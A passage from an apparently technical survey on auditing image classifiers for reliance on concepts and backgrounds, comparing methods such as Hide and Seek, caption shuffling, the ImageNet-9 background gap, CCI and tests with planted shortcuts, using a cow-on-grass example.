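Hide and Seek came first in every row, but its lead over the PCBM was small for ConvNeXt on COCO-Stuff. Its correlations on COCO-Stuff were also low, so its ranking of concepts there often differed from the reference.

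The reference favours a masking method. If black patches disturb the classifier in ways unrelated to the concept, other fills may disturb it similarly and raise the correlation with the reference. TCAV measures the effect of a small step in activation space, so it could disagree with the reference even if it measured that effect perfectly. Tokas and colleagues also used agreement with this reference to choose SigLIP, the number of retrieved images and the factor of 1.5.

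This tuning doesn't explain the whole lead on CelebA. With CLIP in place of SigLIP, the best correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.409, still above TCAV's 0.319. With SigLIP and faces retrieved from two other collections, it was 0.571 for one collection and 0.463 for the other. The COCO-Stuff comparison is less fair, because TCAV learned its concepts from Broden while Hide and Seek retrieved images from COCO-Stuff itself. Tokas and colleagues had to drop 27 of Broden's 170 concepts because many of the images were mislabelled.

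### A reference without masking

To answer the objection about the reference, Tokas and colleagues ran another experiment. They added a solid block, in a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images. They trained a separate classifier for each share from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. A classifier needs the real concepts less when more of its training images contain the block. They measured this shift by subtracting accuracy on images with blocks from accuracy on clean images, then checked whether the average absolute score of the real concepts fell as the classifiers depended more on the block.

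For Hide and Seek, the correlation between the two was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant, and none of the three PCBM versions had the expected sign on both datasets. The appendix is inconsistent about the calculation. Its table refers to the accuracy gap at 11 shares, but its text refers to accuracy on clean images at four.

This is better evidence than the first comparison, because the classifiers' accuracy does not depend on any mask. But it tests only whether the scores shrink on average, not whether they rank the concepts correctly. Hiding random patches might pass the same test, since a classifier that relies only on the block would be unaffected by changes elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't include a score for the block itself, which someone searching for a shortcut would want.

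### Shuffling a concept across captions

Some concepts have no region to hide, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, generate new images instead. They adapt permutation importance, a technique for tabular data in which one shuffles a single column across the rows and measures how much worse the model performs:

1. Write a caption for each test image that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
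2. Generate an image from each caption with a diffusion model, and measure the classifier's performance on these images, a′.
3. Shuffle one concept, j, across the captions and leave the others in place. Generate new images and measure the performance again, aⱼ.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and average a′ − aⱼ, which is the importance of the concept.

Jabbour and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside the class. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

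Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a score of 1 if the image contains grass and 0 otherwise. The test set has two cows with grass and two camels without, so the AUROC is 1. Randomly shuffling which images have grass lowers the AUROC to 0.5 on average, so the importance of grass, measured as the drop in AUROC, is 0.5. In a second test set, one cow and one camel have grass and the other two animals don't. The AUROC is now 0.5 before the shuffle and 0.5 on average after it, so the importance is zero, although the classifier still uses only grass.

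The method therefore measures how much the concept helps the classifier on a particular test set. A balanced test set, which is usually good practice, can hide a shortcut completely. A test set in which nearly every image has the concept can do the same, because shuffling then changes few captions. If 95% of the captions mention grass, a shuffle changes only about 10% of them.

Jabbour and colleagues checked the rankings using concept bottleneck models, whose final weights show how much each concept counts. The first test used 100 classifiers of images with coloured shapes. The second used 15 classifiers that recognised homes and hotels, each trained on photographs in which one object, such as a couch, perfectly predicted the label. The third used six scene classifiers trained on ordinary data. The table gives the correlation between each method's importance scores and the weights.

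| Test | Caption shuffling | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rooms with one dominant object | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary scenes | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The last row doesn't establish which method did best, since the 95% interval for caption shuffling runs from −0.05 to 0.66. The comparison also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The ranking was based on how far each map overlapped with each object, and every position with a Grad-CAM value above zero counted, so faint traces mattered as much as the brightest spots.

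### Dependence on the generator

Jabbour and colleagues could also shuffle the concepts inside the bottleneck models, without generating images. The results of the two kinds of shuffling had a correlation of 0.98 for the shapes, 0.90 for the rooms and 0.49 for the scenes, so the method worked less well as the images became harder to generate.

They recommend two checks. First, the classifier should perform about as well on images generated from the original captions as on real ones, which only three of the six classifiers did in the scene test. Second, a separate network that recognises concepts should fail to recognise the shuffled concept but still recognise the others.

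Jabbour and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis perfectly. Shuffling sex in the captions lowered its AUROC from 1.00 to 0.53, so the classifier seemed to depend on sex almost entirely. But in the second check, shuffling the patients' characteristics also affected how well the second network recognised lung opacities and lesions. They conclude that the classifier relies on sex either directly or through such correlated findings.

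Goyal and colleagues had earlier used another kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, to change a concept in one image at a time. In one photograph, removing a person's eyeglasses lowered the classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40, because 95% of the women in the training data wore glasses, compared with only 5% of the men.

They also tested the approach on composite images of bathrooms and showers, where they could add or remove a pasted object exactly. The object's true effect on one classifier was 0.69. Generating both versions of an image from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, but encoding a real image and regenerating it without the object gave only 0.35, so an imperfect generator can roughly halve the estimated effect.

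Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests for any generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails either test probably gives wrong estimates, but one that passes both can still give a wrong estimate for a particular concept, such as grass.

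### Changing one concept and nothing else

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that Hide and Seek cannot score lighting or happiness, because no set of patches contains them. A generator can turn day into night, but it is hard to check that nothing else has changed.

Like CAVLI, Hide and Seek cannot separate concepts that share a region, such as a smile and lipstick. Making the concepts' text vectors perpendicular does not change this.

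Image-editing methods can change an attribute without hiding the region, but they often change correlated attributes too. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a method that put dark patches on some women's chins when used to make young faces look old. In the training data, older men tended to have beards. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace such errors in diffusion models to a setting that controls how strongly the model follows its instructions. Usually, one setting applies to all attributes, so it also amplifies those that should stay fixed. Giving each attribute its own setting reduced the unwanted changes.

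Editors also alter pixels far from the target. *PaintBench* (2026) divides the number of pixels that editing models changed by the number that the task required. The ratio was typically between 1 and 8 for the largest regions, and between 50 and 1,400 for the smallest. An auditor who asks an editor to remove a small ear tag from a cow may therefore be measuring the effect of many other changes. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) investigates whether unrequested changes reflect relations that editors have learned about the world. If they do, editing the grass is especially likely to affect the things that usually go with it, which an auditor most needs to hold constant.

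Checking each edit is therefore essential. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) outlines the target automatically and counts the changed pixels inside and outside it. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. The results matched one human annotator's judgments in 90% of cases and another's in 95%.

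These thresholds come from a test of whether models that answer questions about images give consistent explanations, and they are too loose for measuring reliance. If the target covers a tenth of the picture, an edit could pass even if it changed an area equal to just over 1% of the picture inside the target and almost 27% outside it. For the cow, an auditor can keep the animal unchanged by pasting its original pixels back after the edit.

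Grass is difficult for the opposite reason, because it often covers most of the photograph. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) measured dependence on context by removing objects and filling the gaps with an inpainting model. This worked well for medium-sized objects but was less reliable for large ones, where the model had to generate most of the image. The researchers therefore did not try to remove roads, skies or fields in the segmentation experiments.

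### Images the classifier has never seen

Masked images can mislead here, as in LIME, because they look unlike the training images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan that a classifier had correctly labelled "tumor". The label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" instead of causing random errors. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which convolutional networks got the class wrong whichever small part of the image was hidden, apparently because they responded to the pattern of the mask.

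If masks lower a classifier's probability of "cow" whatever they cover, every concept will seem to support "cow". Researchers can check for this by hiding unrelated regions of the same size. Suppose hiding grass lowers the probability of "cow" by 0.20, while hiding equally large areas of sky and trees lowers it by 0.15. Most of the drop then probably comes from the mask or the general loss of background, and only about 0.05 is specific to grass.

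Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the classifier's logits with a linear formula, fitted so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the original. The correction made LIME's rankings more accurate on brain scans, but it treats every change in prediction after masking as an error, even changes that occur because the classifier relied on the hidden region. An auditor who uses the correction should also report the uncorrected drop.

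No fill is neutral, because networks respond to the fill as well as to the pixels left visible. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) kept an object's pixels unchanged, painted everything else grey and tested whether ten networks could still match the object to others of its category. Accuracy fell to between 28% and 67% of its value for full images. When a match failed, the network's representation of the object was on average slightly closer to objects on plain backgrounds than to its own category.

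Averaged over the ten networks, accuracy fell to 20% of its original value for the smallest third of objects but only to 80% for the largest third. A classifier may thus seem to depend on the pasture far more when a cow is distant than when it is close up, partly because the grey fill covers more of the image when the cow is distant. The ranking of the networks, however, barely changed when Meivar and Avidan used black, blurred or scrambled fills, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Comparing two classifiers with the same masks is therefore safer than treating the size of either one's drop as a measure of how much it depends on the background.

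## Measuring reliance on backgrounds

An auditor can replace a background more cleanly than most concepts, by cutting out the animal and pasting its pixels unchanged onto another background. Auditors usually measure reliance by the resulting drop in accuracy, which is easy to obtain but mixes the effect of the background with several others.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the standard benchmark. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. The researchers cut out the objects and made several versions of each image. Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another image of the same class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus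 its accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on the nine classes only.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| **Background gap** | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

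Mixed-Same controls for the rough edges and traces of the old background that pasting leaves. The first network loses 13.9 points between Original and Mixed-Same, even though the background still suits the class. Comparing Original directly with Mixed-Rand would give a loss of 19.9 points, more than three times the 6.0-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

The two networks are about equally accurate on the original photographs, but one's gap is more than twice the other's. Across ten networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding images barely changed it.

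They also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. One version hid the object by covering it with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. The researchers avoided inpainting because a model filling in a flower might well add an insect. The covered box still indicated the object's size, which probably explains part of the 40 to 50%, since a network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

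High accuracy from backgrounds alone shows that they are informative, but a classifier may not use them when the object is visible. To measure this use, Xiao and colleagues counted the photographs that a network classified correctly in the original version but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. They estimated that about 35% of photographs required the background, though pasting must have caused some of those failures. They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This worst-case figure gives little indication of how often such combinations would occur.

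### What later models score

The gap has not disappeared, but scores from different studies are hard to compare.

| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE encoder | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP encoder | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA encoder | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |
| DINOv2, base size | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

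The first three rows come from *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which compares ways of training a network on images and captions. Each encoder was frozen, and a linear classifier learned the nine classes from its output. The other rows come from *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), which tested classifiers for the full set of ImageNet classes. The difference between 11 and 6 points may come from the classes as much as from the encoders, since classifiers trained on nine classes also had a larger gap in the 2020 results.

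The choice of reference also matters here. *LeVLJEPA* reports the smallest loss for its own encoder when loss is measured from the original photographs, but SigLIP has a slightly smaller background gap, at 11.1 points compared with 11.3 for the LeVLJEPA encoder.

The iFAM model of Aniraj and colleagues has two stages. The first examines the whole photograph and selects the regions that belong to the object, and the second classifies the object from those regions alone. The model has to mask the background at the input of the second stage, before the layers mix background information into the activations on the object. The classification can still depend partly on the background, because the first stage uses it to choose the regions.

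### Why a fall in accuracy is not the same as reliance

The difference in accuracy between two backgrounds shows only the net change in correct answers. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 cows on pasture and 70 of the same cows on sand. On sand, it may have lost ten cows and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. The gap is ten points in both cases, but the background changes four times as many answers in the second. Accuracy also doesn't reflect sharp drops in the cow logit that leave the label unchanged.

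Comparing each photograph with an edited copy avoids both problems. *DECAF* (You, 2026) audited 72 models on ImageNet-9 in this way. It counted a model as relying on a photograph's background if the model classified the photograph correctly with a same-class background, but switching to a random-class background changed the predicted label or lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.

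You also tested a measure that averages over partly hidden images, as LIME does. The method starts from one blurred image and gradually reveals two versions of a photograph, such as a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. At each stage, it records the difference between the two outputs.

| Differences at the three stages | Average size | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | All evidence, since every difference agrees with the final one |
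| −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | One third contradiction, two thirds evidence |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.2 | All fragility, since no difference remains at the end |

The average is the same in each row, but in the last row the complete images get the same output. Across the audit, revealing the images patch by patch instead of unblurring them raised the average size by almost 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A large response to partly hidden images can therefore be caused mostly by hiding parts of them.

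The plain difference between the two complete versions was best at finding photographs whose label or confidence depended on the background, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.93 for the evidence score. This is unsurprising, because the same comparison defines the behaviour. But it is also the comparison an auditor wants, and it needs only two runs of the classifier.

The conclusion can depend on what the new background is compared with. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and onto plain grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on horses changed as follows relative to grey.

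| Background | Change in accuracy on horses (points) |
|---|---|
| Trees | −0.8 |
| Sky | −3.5 |
| Sea | −8.6 |
| Grass | −9.0 |
| Snow | −10.7 |
| Building | −13.8 |

Grass seems to count against the label "horse" when compared with flat grey, but to help by 4.8 points when compared with a building. A likely reason is that any textured background makes a pasted animal harder to pick out than flat grey does. Comparing grass with another natural surface is a better test of whether grass supports a label than comparing it with grey.

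Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings, which changes only the edges and some resampling. Li left out of the main test any classifier whose number of correct answers shifted by more than 8 out of 800. On one set of photographs, this removed 6 of 20 classifiers. The check is worth copying, but it is also a net count, so it could miss gains and losses that cancel.

### Sorting the errors by their source

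Benchmarks of unedited photographs avoid pasting, but they can't keep everything except the background the same. CounterAnimal, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. Half show the animals against common backgrounds and half against uncommon ones, such as grass for polar bears. The individual animals, their poses and their distances from the camera also differ between the two halves.

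Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore asked how many of the errors on CounterAnimal came from the background. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works on CLIP models, which label a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names:

1. Run the photograph through CLIP's vision transformer and collect one vector per patch. The model in the main tests has 14 × 14 patches.
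2. Group similar patch vectors into clusters. The paper's illustrations use seven, which might correspond to the animal, the grass and the sky.
3. Choose a cluster and block attention to its patches in every layer. Attention is the step in which a transformer passes information between patches, so the image's overall vector no longer receives anything from that cluster.
4. Measure how far the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the label's vector falls.
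5. Repeat this for every cluster, and divide each fall by the sum of all the falls.

Suppose the similarity to "cow" is 0.30. It falls by 0.06 without the animal, by 0.03 without the grass and by 0.01 without the sky. Dividing each fall by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Falls of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same weights, so the raw falls should be reported too. The division also gives misleading weights when hiding a cluster raises the similarity. If hiding the sky raised it by 0.08, the sum would shrink to 0.01 and the weights would become 6, 3 and −8.

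CCI needs no fill colour because it does not change the pixels. On ImageNet, its deletion area was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the best competing method, and its insertion area was 0.42, compared with 0.38. But blocking part of a network's attention puts the network in an unusual state, so CCI does not fully avoid the problem of missing regions.

To sort the errors, Agarwal and colleagues made a CCI map for the label that CLIP wrongly chose. They outlined the foreground with a segmentation model and attributed the error to the foreground or the background based on how much the map overlapped with each. For foreground errors, they used the language model GPT-4o to assess whether the two labels referred to things that look alike, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

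| CounterAnimal | Misclassified | Share of errors driven by the background | Background-driven errors among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| Hard half | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |

The third column shows the paper's main finding, that the share of errors driven by the background is almost the same in both halves. About 60% of all the errors were confusions between similar animals. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap is a poor measure of background reliance. The last column, which multiplies the previous two, shows that background-driven errors were still about 70% more frequent in the hard half, but they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

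### When changing the background matters more than the errors suggest

The same researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the backgrounds themselves. For their benchmark COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a farmyard, a living room and open grassland. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 percentage points lower on the 33,000 edited images than on the originals. It fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, but little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes.

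The two results are compatible, partly because COVAR's changes are more drastic. A polar bear on grass is unusual, but less so than a submarine in a living room. The editing model may also have altered the objects, and COVAR has no counterpart to Mixed-Same to show how much the editing alone lowers accuracy.

Another reason is how CCI assigns errors. Suppose the animal in a photograph contributes 5.0 to the score for "cow" and 5.5 to the score for "ox", and grass adds 1.0 to "cow" alone. On grass, the classifier predicts "cow" by 6.0 to 5.5. If the grass is replaced with sand, which adds nothing to either score, it predicts "ox" by 5.5 to 5.0. A map for "ox" highlights the animal, so CCI counts the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though replacing the grass caused it.

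This probably happened often in COVAR. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the images with edited backgrounds, but only 15.6% of those errors counted as background-driven, or about 7.5% of all the edited images. Even if CLIP had made no such errors on the original images, they would explain less than a third of the 23.78-point fall in accuracy. The rest presumably includes errors caused by editing damage and errors on objects that were harder to recognize without a familiar background.

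Counting background-driven errors also misses correct answers that depend on the background. In the example, the cow on grass gets the right label only because of the pasture. Agarwal and colleagues show a real case in which CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. If every test image had the expected scene, a third of a classifier's correct answers could depend on the background without it making any background-driven errors. Applying CCI to correct predictions as well would catch some of these cases, but swapping the background tests for them directly.

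The size of the object also matters. When the researchers shrank the object, the share of the same CLIP model's errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. The model labeled one shrunken elephant near a railway track a "freight car". An audit that uses only close-ups of cows will therefore miss the photographs where the pasture most affects the model's answer.

### Context scores in detectors

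Object detectors and segmenters mark where an object is, which gives an auditor a ready-made border between object and background. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, used that border to measure how far each learned pattern concerns the background. They treated every feature map in a layer as a concept, and people named it afterwards from example images. Its context score is

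C = average over images of (positive attribution outside the object) / (all positive attribution).

A score of 0 means the pattern contributes only from within the object, and a score of 1 means it contributes only from outside it.

The context score depends on how one measures attribution. Raw activations show where a pattern occurs, whether or not the detection uses it. Suppose a picture shows three giraffes, and a feature map for spotted skin has a total activation of 4 on the first and 3 on each of the others. When the detector marks the first giraffe, the other two count as background, so the context score based on activations is 6/10 = 0.6. But the detector may hardly use the other two to detect the first. If layer-wise relevance propagation, starting from this one detection, assigns 4.5 to the first giraffe and 0.5 to the rest, the score is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

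To check the scores, the researchers disturbed the backgrounds with noise or flat colour and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. Scores based on concept-specific relevance maps had a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 from this measured sensitivity, compared with 0.40 for scores based on raw activations. The activation scores ranked the concepts almost as well, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 across four networks, against 0.55 to 0.80 for the relevance maps. Their main error was to overstate how sensitive the concepts were to the background. One weakness of the check is that it measures changes in relevance rather than in the detector's output.

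Two interventions support the method. A detector that had found a frisbee partly through patterns that respond to dogs missed it after the researchers painted out the dog. Switching off the dog patterns inside the network lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. Dependence between two objects could also be stronger in one direction. Removing the patterns for people hurt the detection of surfboards more than removing the patterns for surfboards hurt the detection of people. In the training data, 97% of pictures with a surfboard also showed a person, but only 5% of pictures with a person showed a surfboard.

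### How mismatch affects recognition

Newer experiments vary how poorly the background fits the object instead of contrasting right and wrong backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues ranked pairings of objects and scenes by how similar their classes are in the representations of trained classifiers. All 35 models they tested did worse on less fitting backgrounds, and accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges. It did not take the same form when they measured distance by the meanings of words, so "mismatch" here means distance in the classifiers' representations.

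When shown backgrounds with no object, six of the models picked the correct class out of 1,000 options 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong guesses fell among the 25 classes closest to the correct one. However, unfitting scenes did not always lower accuracy. Against some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, accuracy rose with distance. The reason is unknown.

Bersch and colleagues examined the errors mentioned earlier, in which many patches of a vision transformer pointed to the correct object. In 98.7% of these errors, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring labels. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two labels, based partly on how compactly their patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. The researchers chose the rule using the same images, so these figures are optimistic.

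In Li's experiment, some combinations of object and background lowered accuracy more than others. Li used half of 40 classifiers to search for the assignment of objects to backgrounds that lowered accuracy most, then tested it on the other half with new photographs. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the paste-back check, accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest losses. Rarity alone does not explain these losses, because buildings appear in 37% of the aeroplane pictures in the collection Li used. An average over classes can therefore hide a loss on the combination that matters to a user. Comparisons between classifiers were more stable, since none of the 79 pairs with a reliable leader changed order on the hardest assignment.

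### Useful context and harmful shortcuts

Finding that a classifier relies on grass does not show that it is faulty. People also use scenes to recognise objects, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Whether this reliance does harm depends on where the classifier will be used.

Suppose classifier A relies on the pasture in the background and recognises 98% of cows on grass but 70% elsewhere, while classifier B recognises 95% everywhere. If 95% of the cows in actual use are on grass, A recognises 96.6% of all cows and is the better choice. If only 80% are, A recognises 92.4% and B is better. The two perform equally when about 89% of the cows are on grass. This calculation treats all errors alike, which is wrong for a system that has to spot stray cows on a road, where B is preferable however rare such cows are.

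It also leaves out false positives. A classifier that uses grass may label a horse in a meadow "cow", and testing only on images of cows will not reveal this error.

Training a network on images with swapped backgrounds indicates how much accuracy it loses by giving up context. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand images was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the originals, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates the procedure. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds using a few hundred labelled images, an inpainting model completes the backgrounds, and the classifier trains on random combinations of objects and backgrounds.

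They tested it on the waterbirds and landbirds described earlier, with training data in which the habitat always matched the bird. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.4% after ordinary training and 92.2% with swapped backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer gave 90.7% when the training data included some mismatched birds, but 15.1% when it included none. So the cue can be removed even if the original photographs contain no counterexamples, but someone has to create them.

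Backgrounds also affected large general-purpose models. Without any training on the task, CLIP scored 31.5% in the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6% despite instructions to ignore the background. Some of these errors may reflect uncertainty about which species count as waterbirds, since CLIP's accuracy over all groups was only 60%.

### Auditing the cow classifier

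For the cow on grass, these experiments suggest the following sequence:

1. Collect photographs of cows on pasture, both near and distant, and outline each animal.
2. Paste each cow back onto its own surroundings to measure the effect of pasting.
3. Paste the same cows onto other pastures, sand, snow and roads, without changing the animal's pixels.
4. Compare the versions of each photograph in pairs. Record the change in the cow logit, the labels lost and gained, and what replaced "cow".
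5. Change one property of the pasture at a time, such as its colour.
6. Run the classifier on empty pastures and on horses and sheep in pastures, and count how often it answers "cow".
7. Weight the results by how often each scene will occur in use and by what an error there would cost.

Suppose 500 photographs give these averages.

| Version | Cow logit | Labelled "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0 | 96% |
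| Own pasture, pasted back | 8.8 | 95% |
| Another pasture | 8.4 | 93% |
| Another pasture, turned brown | 8.1 | 92% |
| Sand | 6.9 | 81% |

The logit falls by 2.1 when the original background is replaced with sand, but 0.6 of that fall also occurs when the cow is moved to another pasture. The change from pasture to sand therefore accounts for a drop of 1.5 in the logit and 12 points in accuracy. Turning the grass brown lowers the logit by only 0.3, so most of the effect does not depend on the grass being green. If the labels that replace "cow" on sand are mostly "camel", the sand is probably adding evidence for "camel", and testing the cow on snow or a road would help separate that effect from the loss of the grass.

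## Checking a score against models whose shortcuts are known

Nobody knows in advance how far an ordinary cow classifier relies on grass, so an auditor has no right answer to check its grass score against. The auditor can create a known answer by training some classifiers on data with a planted shortcut and others on data without it. A useful score should separate the two groups. In the experiment with planted letters, the researchers knew which letters to test, but an auditor who receives a finished classifier often has no list of shortcuts to test.

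### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) simulated that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, the target class.

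To confirm what a network had learned, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to classes other than the target. They then added the signal and measured the fraction of labels that changed to the target class. For example, a network scores 0.9 if adding a tag changes 180 of 200 labels to that class. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as shortcut models and networks scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class as clean. This is a strong reference because it depends only on the network's behaviour, not on any explanation.

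The researchers then made attribution maps for tagged images and compared them with a picture in which only the tag is bright. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Attribution map | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, clean model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
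| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in both shortcut models and clean ones. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in networks that ignored it than in networks that relied on it. A bright tag on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. The maps also failed to show reliance on the blurred background. In the hand networks that relied on it, the similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.21.

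Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of shortcut and clean models on images without the signal, the only kind an unsuspecting auditor might have. They conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to the tag. But for hands, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. Two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

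TCAV did better on false alarms, since its scores did not suggest that clean models relied on the planted signals. When the researchers tested for those signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores of shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly. The scores for these concepts therefore did not clearly reveal a shortcut that was missing from the list. Automatic concept discovery would not have helped much, because the segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

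The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their estimated influence on the prediction for a test image. It could expose a known shortcut if the test image contained the shortcut signal. But one common quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images from the test image's own class, was higher for shortcut models, making them look more trustworthy.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

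| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores without a warning rated it 3, one point below the clean model. They may have noticed that something was wrong, but that rating would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

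### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people overlook it. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple synthetic images. They then trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. They used 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing, so guessing would be right half the time.

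| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts read from the activations | 72% | 71% | 74% |

With attribution maps, accuracy was 84 to 90% even on images from the target class that did not contain the artefact. This weakens the claim that such images reveal nothing. But the second classifier had been trained on 140 models labelled with their status, all with the same artefact as the test models, so the shortcut was "unknown" only in that nobody had named it. An auditor with one cow classifier has no such set of labelled models.

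Cardozo and colleagues also criticise similarity as a measure. In a test with artificial explanations, maps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the correct map, but the second classifier did no better than guessing on the noise maps. Similarity scores therefore need a random baseline as much as TCAV scores do.

### How a correlated concept gets a high score

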